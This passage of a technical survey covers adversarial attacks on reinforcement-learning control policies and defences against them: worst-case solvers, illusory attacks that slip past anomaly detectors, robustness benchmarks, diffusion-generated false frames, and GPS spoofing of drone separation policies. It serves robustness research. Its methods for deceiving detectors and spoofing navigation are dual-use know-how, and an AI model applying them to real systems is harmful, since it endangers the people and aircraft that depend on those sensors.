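The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best worst-case return for each belief about the true state. The lower bound starts from the lowest possible reward at every step, and the upper bound from the highest. The solver then tightens both by solving a series of one-step games, as *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes.

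For a sorting robot with equally likely starts, the first bounds are 0 and 10. In the one-step game, the robot can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin, and the attacker can limit it to 0.5 by always reporting "L". The new bounds are $0.5+0.9\times0=0.5$ and $0.5+0.9\times10=9.5$. The next round gives 0.95 and 9.05. The gap shrinks by a tenth each round, and both bounds approach 5.

A larger game has too many beliefs for the solver to update the bounds at every one. The solver therefore starts from the initial belief and repeatedly follows the branch that contributes most to the remaining gap, taking the branch's probability into account. It updates the bounds at the beliefs it reaches and stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough.

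The lower bound also comes with a policy that earns at least that much against every attacker. The robot can follow this policy using only its own record of reports and actions. It doesn't need a correct belief, which it couldn't compute without knowing the attacker's strategy. The policy therefore avoids the main objection to Bayesian estimation under attack, which is that no fixed sensor model describes the attacker.

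### A small game where the attacker's memory matters

Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game that they could also solve by hand. The robot first chooses A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2. It then receives a report of its state and chooses one of three actions. The risky action earns 2 in state 2 and loses 2 in the other states. The safe action loses 1 in state 2 and earns 0 in the other states. The third action is never better than the safe one. The attacker can report the true state, or it can report state 1 as 2, state 2 as 3, or state 3 as 1.

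An attacker that remembers the first choice can hide the state completely by always reporting state 3 after A and state 2 after B. The robot's best option is then the risky action, which averages 0. An attacker without memory must treat state 2 the same way after both choices, so it can't fully hide the state in both cases. Its best rule leaves the robot with 0.25.

When both sides have memory, the robot's value therefore falls from 0.25 to 0. The attacker's memory causes the entire drop. The robot gets 0.25 only if the attacker first commits to a memoryless rule and the robot then picks its best reply. If the robot must commit first, it can guarantee 0 with or without memory by always taking the risky action. A robot's own memory cannot reduce what it can guarantee, because the robot can ignore that memory.

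### Atari Freeway and the limits of the solver

The second experiment used Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, with 12 decisions lasting 30 frames each. In the standard version, the best policy was a fixed sequence of moves that ignored the screen, so false reports could not affect it. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started the game in one of two equally likely positions, chosen so that their screens were similar enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other. The attacker's budget was equivalent to changing every pixel by about 2.7 brightness levels.

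| Setting | Robot's value |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker, memory on both sides | 0.817 |
| Attacker, no memory on either side | 0.759 |

Memory recovered about 59% of the value that the memoryless robot lost to the attacker. The solver bounded the value with memory between 0.8166 and 0.8169, but the memoryless value is only approximate, so the size of the benefit is less certain. The problem also favours memory, because the robot has only two starting positions to tell apart and later frames can help it do so.

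Freeway took just two seconds to solve, because many of its states behave identically and the program could merge them. Randomly generated games with four actions were much slower:

| Steps | States | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes |

Kaplowitz and colleagues estimate that adding two steps to a game multiplies the solving time by 20 to 30, though the last two increases in the table are larger. Even at a factor of 20, a 20-step game would take more than two centuries on the same computer. Memory would run out sooner, since the 10-step game already used 8.6 gigabytes. Approximate solvers could handle longer games, but without the guaranteed bounds.

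### Attacks that look like normal operation

A robot can also use memory to look for signs of an attack and switch to a safe mode if it finds them. Ordinary attacks are fairly easy to detect because each false report is chosen for its immediate effect on the robot, so the sequence of reports often breaks the laws of motion. Defences that repair implausible reports benefit from the same weakness. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best diffusion-based defences withstand attacks of limited size even when the budget is large.

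Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how much damage an attacker can do while keeping the reports statistically normal. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of all the reports and actions in an episode without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attacker $\nu$. An illusory attack minimises the robot's return subject to

$$D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\zeta$$

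where $D$ is the relative entropy and $\zeta$ limits how detectable the attack is. If $\zeta=0$, the two distributions are identical, and no test of the reports and actions can do better than guessing, however much the robot remembers.

Flipping every report in the sorting example is a perfect illusory attack, because the two sides are equally likely. Suppose instead that each episode has one step and the part is on the left a third of the time. Flipping every report would make the part appear on the left two-thirds of the time, which the robot could notice after enough episodes. To stay hidden, the attacker can flip every report of a left part but only half the reports of a right part, so that "L" appears a third of the time, as it would without an attack. Staying hidden reduces the damage in this case, because a robot that follows the reports is right in a third of the episodes, whereas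 it would never be right if the attacker flipped every report.

Franzmeyer and colleagues built a perfect attack on simulated robots using the symmetry of the starting positions. The attacker first reports the mirror image of the true starting state, such as a pole leaning left when it leans right. It then simulates how that false state would change in response to the robot's actions, and reports the simulated states. The robot sees a completely realistic episode that has little to do with its true situation.

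They also trained attackers with a small positive $\zeta$ and compared them with ordinary learned attackers of the kind Zhang and colleagues introduced. A detector trained on normal episodes looked for anomalies, and its threshold was set to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. The table shows the robot's return, with the share of episodes flagged by the detector in brackets.

| Robot | No attack | Ordinary attack | Trained illusory attack | Mirrored start |
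|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The illusory attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones but still ruined performance in most cases, and the detector almost never flagged them. Ten students also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and marked those that looked different from normal. They marked 81% of the videos with ordinary learned attacks but only 32% of those with illusory attacks, about the same as the 34% they marked among videos with no attack. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot illusory attacks.

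The robots in these tests used ordinary PPO policies that had not been trained under attack, so the results show that detection failed, but not that every policy with memory would fail. The attacker also needed a good model of the dynamics and a lot of freedom to change the reports. On a scale where the largest normal reading is 1, the limit on changes was 0.2 for the trained attacks and 1 for the mirrored start.

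If the attacker has a smaller budget, memory can still help a robot that never detects the attack. A robot that tracks all the states consistent with its reports, as Sun and Zheng proposed, keeps the true state among them even if the false reports look normal. If the attacker can replace the reports entirely, the set of possible states is too large to help, and the robot needs a reading that the attacker can't alter. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend securing the sensors and their connections, as well as building better detectors.

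## How far a robustness score carries over to other attacks and real faults

A policy that scores well under attack may still fail in use because the test attacker was weak or because real sensors err in ways the perturbation set leaves out.

### The test with 2,328 attackers

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues applied their test with 2,328 attackers to the RaC methods and to combinations of penalties. The attackers covered 776 combinations of training settings, each with three random seeds, and came from three families: PA-AD, SA-RL (the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues) and Robust SARSA. Robust SARSA learns to estimate the policy's Q-values, then looks for the report that leads to the action with the lowest estimate. Testing one method on one robot took about 1,382 processor-hours, or 58 days on a single processor.

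Each cell gives the score with correct reports, followed by the lowest score under attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
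| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL lost its entire score, while RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of the SA-Reg penalty during training, lost less than 4%. On Walker2d, SA-Reg's score fell from 6,129 to 401. Policies trained with the same penalty had kept scores of 2,468 and 2,908 on that robot in the 2020 and 2021 tests. Those policies were different, so stronger attackers may explain only part of the drop. A method's result on one robot also poorly predicts its result on another. RADIAL kept 99% of its score on HalfCheetah but only 17% on Walker2d.

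No family of attack was reliably the strongest. In theory, PA-AD finds the best attack. It also supplied more than half of the attackers, but it produced the lowest score in only 3 of the 24 cells. Robust SARSA produced the lowest score in 13, using about an eighth of the processor time. Testing with PA-AD alone would therefore have overrated most of these policies, though in many cases only slightly.

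The scores also leave out the worst episodes. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters before averaging. A robot that walked normally in 80% of episodes and fell at once in the other 20% would score about the same as one that never fell.

### How the choice of policies affects the comparison

Andam and colleagues trained many policies with each method and kept those that scored well without an attack. They then discarded the ones that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers, ran the full test on the rest, and reported the policy that did best under attack.

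The first step can remove the most robust policies. A heavier SA-Reg penalty usually lowers ordinary performance somewhat, so a policy trained that way may be filtered out before it is attacked. The SA-Reg result on Walker2d fits this pattern, because the reported policy has the second-highest score in its column without an attack and the second-lowest with one. A less strict filter might have kept a policy that walked more slowly but held up better under attack.

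The last step has the opposite effect because it picks the best of several policies using the same attackers used for the published score. A newly trained policy would probably do worse. Selecting this way also favours methods with more settings to try. For each choice of learning rates, the search covered 8 combinations of the other settings for SA-Reg and could cover 48 for RaC-SA, counting the three tolerances for lost return.

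RaC-SA's scores depend on the tolerance, so an engineer still has to tune it. The published scores come from a tolerance of 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. With 20% on every robot, the scores against Robust SARSA would have been 4,435 on HalfCheetah, 1,226 on Hopper and 4,564 on Walker2d, which are still good. With 50%, the Walker2d score would have been 1,679.

The version of WocaR-RL that collapsed was also the reduced one, without its usual SA-Reg penalty. Selection alone could explain a difference of a hundred or so points, such as that between RaC-SA and RaC-Mono on HalfCheetah, but it can't easily explain differences of several thousand points between methods.

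### Errors that matter in one coordinate and not in another

All of these attackers could change every coordinate by the same amount, which is realistic for few machines. In the Hopper test of Chen, Liu and Katz, even a constant error of 0.2 in the reported height cut the average score from 3,548 to 2,169. With the same error in the torso's angle, the average score was 3,576.

The ranking of coordinates by sensitivity depends on the size of the error, so rescaling each coordinate once can't fix this. An error of 0.2 in the torso's angular velocity was almost harmless, with a score of 3,396, but an error of 0.4 did more damage there than in any other coordinate. Sensitivity also varies with the state, since a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing firmly.

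Chen and colleagues start from a tolerated loss of discounted return, $\beta$, and compute a budget $r_i(s)$ for each coordinate $i$ in each state. They look for the largest budgets, added up over the coordinates and averaged over the states the policy visits, that satisfy

$$\max_{\nu}\,\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\big]\le\beta$$

By the identity of Kakade and Langford, this loss depends on the states that the misled policy reaches, which nobody knows before choosing the attacker. Chen and colleagues use the states of the unattacked policy instead and add a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for reports that change the action distribution a lot. They then approximate the loss in each state by a quadratic function of the error. Let $g_i(s)$ be the slope of the policy's expected advantage as coordinate $i$ of the report changes, and let $m_i(s)$ be an upper estimate of the curvature, including the penalty.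 The best budgets are

$$r_i(s)=\frac{k-|g_i(s)|}{m_i(s)}$$

where $k$ is a single number, estimated from ordinary episodes, that uses up the tolerance. If $k=0.05$, a coordinate with slope 0.01 and curvature 0.2 gets a budget of 0.2, and one with slope 0.04 and curvature 0.5 gets only 0.02.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance $\beta$, but for their settings that limit is at least two million times the square of the largest advantage, so the evidence has to come from experiments. They tested 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance, and in 77% of them none of four attackers caused a loss above the tolerance. Some failures were large. On Walker2d with a tolerance of 40, the loss reached 106 for ordinary PPO and 128 for PPO with the SA-Reg penalty.

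A uniform budget gives much less control over how much return is lost. On HalfCheetah, a budget of 0.15 reduced ordinary PPO's discounted return of 422 by 321, but reduced the SA-Reg policy's return of 349 by only 10.

Even when the tolerance holds, the robot may fall over, because with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards late in an episode count for very little. On Hopper with $\beta=40$, the SA-Reg policy lost at most 31 points of discounted return, yet the PA-AD attack reduced its total episode score from 3,203 to 1,198.

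These sets describe the policy's weak points, not the sensor's errors, and they ignore correlations between coordinates. An engineer can still compare them with the sensor's errors. If a height sensor is known to err by more than $r_i(s)$ in states the robot often visits, the robot needs a better sensor or a different policy.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

Camera images need a different kind of test, because many ordinary faults change a lot of pixels. Shifting a frame by one pixel turns pixels along the edge of a white ball from white to black, the largest possible change. Any test with a small per-pixel budget therefore excludes the shifted frame, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

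Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies on slightly rotated or shifted images. On Pong, a rotation of 3 degrees reduced an ordinary policy's score to −20.6, and a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other reduced it to −21. An attack that used the policy's own network to find a small harmful change reduced it to −20.8. A small accidental camera movement could therefore do as much damage as an attacker with full access to the policy.

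The paper is best known for its claim that adversarial training makes policies more fragile to natural changes than ordinary training does, but the evidence depends on the type of change. In the main comparison on BankHeist and Pong, most changes were so strong that every policy lost nearly all its score, so those results don't show which training method is more robust. The exception was blur, where adversarial training helped. On BankHeist, blur reduced the ordinary policy's score by 98% and the SA-Reg policy's score by less than 1%.

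The claim rests on a second test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness and contrast, rotations, and image-compression artefacts. Ordinary policies withstood a wider range of these changes than adversarially trained ones. For instance, adding between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels to every pixel made the adversarially trained policy fail completely but barely affected the ordinary one. Atari studies usually train and test with budgets of one to three levels, so this range lies outside the perturbation set. Adversarial training gave no guarantee there, but it apparently removed some tolerance that the ordinary policy had.

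Korkmaz attributes this to spatial frequency. Attacks mostly add fine detail, so a policy trained to resist them may become more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. That would fit the results for blur, which removes fine detail, but it fits the results for compression less well. Compression also removes fine detail, yet it did more harm to the adversarially trained policies.

A later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), looked for the pixels to which a policy is most sensitive. For each frame, it computed the direction in which a small change to the pixels most quickly makes the favoured action less likely, and then found the direction that these had most in common. Policies trained with SA-Reg still had sensitive pixels, but they were in different parts of the screen and concentrated in small separate patches. On RoadRunner and Freeway,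 the policies' sensitivity also jumped more from one frame to the next. The training seems to have moved the weak points without removing them. However, this analysis measures gradients, and a sensitive pixel matters only if a real fault changes it.

In the *RobustRLlib* benchmark, robust methods did better on average than standard ones under both mild and severe changes, although their lead was half as large under severe changes. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make policies more fragile to natural faults, but an engineer can't assume that it protects against faults that weren't included in training.

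### False frames that look real

An attacker can also change what an image shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* uses a diffusion model to generate realistic frames that show a different state of the game. One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the real history and alters the current frame so that the policy immediately makes a bad move. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the policy imagined events that are consistent from frame to frame but lead to poor results in the real game, much like the mirrored episodes of Franzmeyer and colleagues.

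The paper reports that these attacks broke all known defences and cut the reward by more than 50% in several environments. On four measures of image similarity, the false frames were also closer to the real ones than those of earlier attacks. The same attack works against different policies without retraining.

Defences that repair frames don't help in this test because the altered frames contain nothing unrealistic to remove. Making the policy less sensitive to changes in the frame doesn't help either, since a good policy should react to where the ball appears to be. A low score may therefore reflect how much the policy relies on its camera, and better training can't reduce that reliance without making the policy worse at the game.

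### Keeping small aircraft apart when GPS fails

Delivery drones show how these choices work in practice. Each aircraft broadcasts the position from its own GPS receiver so that others can keep their distance. In cities, reflections from buildings cause errors of 10 to 60 metres, and an attacker can also "spoof" the signal by sending a false one. A single fault can corrupt both an aircraft's own position and its view of all the traffic around it.

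Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained a shared policy for small unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) in a traffic simulator. The aircraft cruise at about 20 metres per second along fixed routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each one slows down or speeds up by 2.57 metres per second, or holds its speed. Two aircraft within 100 metres of each other count as a near mid-air collision.

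Their perturbation set has a different limit for each coordinate: 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. Unlike the sets of Chen and colleagues, it comes from what is known about the sensor, with the position limit based on measured GPS errors. A contamination model then determines how often errors occur. With probability $1-R$ the report is correct, and with probability $R$ an attacker replaces it:

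$$x_t=\begin{cases}s_t&\text{with probability }1-R\\ \hat s_t&\text{with probability }R\end{cases}$$

To choose $\hat s_t$, the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method to lower the estimated value $V$, with a separate limit for each coordinate. If $\kappa$ is the list of limits, then

$$\hat s=s-\kappa\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla V(s)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The result is exact if $V$ is linear within the limits and close to exact for small errors, but 60 metres is more than half the required separation.

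The attacker's goal is also questionable. It makes the traffic look as bad as possible, which doesn't necessarily cause the worst action. In the sorting example, $V(L)=V(R)=10$, so this attacker would have no reason to send a false report, even though a false report would make the robot lose its whole reward. Chen and colleagues include an attack with the same goal among their four and class it as one of the weaker ones.

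PPO first trains an ordinary policy on correct reports. A second policy then trains on contaminated reports, with $R$ between 0 and 0.5 and two penalties. One penalises differences between its responses to correct and false reports, as SA-Reg does. The other keeps it close to the first policy when reports are correct. Without the second penalty, training became unstable and near-collisions were frequent even with perfect GPS.

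Over 100 simulated episodes at each level of $R$, the ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until $R$ reached about 0.25, and the robust policy had almost none until about 0.35. At $R=0.95$, far beyond the training range, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 per episode and the robust policy about 5. With correct reports, the two were about equally safe. Zongo and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training, so the results don't show whether it beats SA-Reg or simply adding random noise.

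### Correcting the reports during flight

A runtime filter protects a policy without retraining it. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested two such filters on an ordinary policy. (GNSS, or global navigation satellite systems, includes GPS.) They replaced the contamination model with one in which every report is a blend:

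$$x_t=(1-R)\,s_t+R\,\hat s_t$$

At $R=0.5$, the blend can make every reported position coordinate wrong by up to 30 metres, whereas contamination leaves half of the reports exact and makes the other half wrong by up to 60 metres. Under the blend, the true state is always within $R\kappa$ of the report, and the filter can use this as a firm limit.

Both filters first assume a largest value of $R$ and compute the most dangerous traffic that fits the reports. Suppose one aircraft follows another along a straight east–west route, and the reports put them 250 metres apart and closing at 7.2 metres per second. If the filter assumes $R=0.7$, each position may be off by 42 metres and each speed by 1.4 metres per second. In the worst case, the aircraft are 166 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second. The method isn't exact at short range because it shifts positions by a fixed amount, which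 would move aircraft reported less than 84 metres apart along a coordinate past each other.

The observation filter gives this worst case to the policy as its report, and the policy chooses an action as usual. The action filter lets the policy see the original report, then checks the chosen action against a hand-written rule. The rule uses a safety margin

$$h=d^2-100^2-\alpha\,d\,c$$

for two aircraft at distance $d$ that are closing at speed $c$ along the line between them, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the closing speed. An action passes if the margin one second later is at least 80% of the present one. With $\alpha=5$ seconds, the margin in the example is 9,256. If the follower holds its speed, the margin falls to 6,536 and the action fails. If it slows down, the margin stays at about 9,253 and the action passes.

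The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. The observation filter, with an assumed $R$ of 0.7, greatly reduced near-collisions per episode:

| Actual $R$ | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the levels tested, the near-collision rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02. With perfect GPS, there were 8 near-collisions over 100 episodes with the filter and 2 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An assumed $R$ of 0.1 gave little protection against larger errors, and when the GPS was working, an assumed $R$ of 1 caused more near-collisions than using no filter.

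Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the filters to time horizon. The action filter's rule covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, so overriding one step can spoil the whole sequence. When they gave closing speed a much larger weight, with $\alpha=20$ seconds, the action filter did worse than no filter. A rule learned together with the policy might work better, so they don't dismiss action filters in general. An action filter can also come with a proof that its rule holds, which some regulators may require. The observation filter has no such proof, because its safety depends on how the policy responds to the corrected report. It also assumes that headings are correct, so an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

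### The same aircraft under two error models

When $R$ is close to 1, the two error models are nearly the same, because almost every report is as false as the limits allow. Yet the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode at $R=0.95$ in the first study and 0.67 at $R=1$ in the second. Both studies used the same simulator, similar routes and the same position limits, but the attacker in the first made traffic look dangerous and could also falsify headings, while the one in the second made traffic look safe and could not falsify headings. Other differences, such as the amount of traffic, may also have contributed. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting accidents over a real city.

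Both models also leave out a common way of capturing a drone. The spoofer first matches the genuine signal, takes over the receiver, and then pulls the reported position away slowly enough that the motion still looks plausible. Under contamination, errors occur independently, so at $R=0.35$ the chance of five false reports in a row is only about 0.5%, whereas a spoofer can keep every report false for minutes. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. The observation filter makes no assumption about how errors change over time, so it should work against a slow drift while the total error stays within the filter's assumed limit (42 metres per coordinate in the example). Once the drift passes that limit, the filter's computed "worst case" may be safer than the drone's true state.
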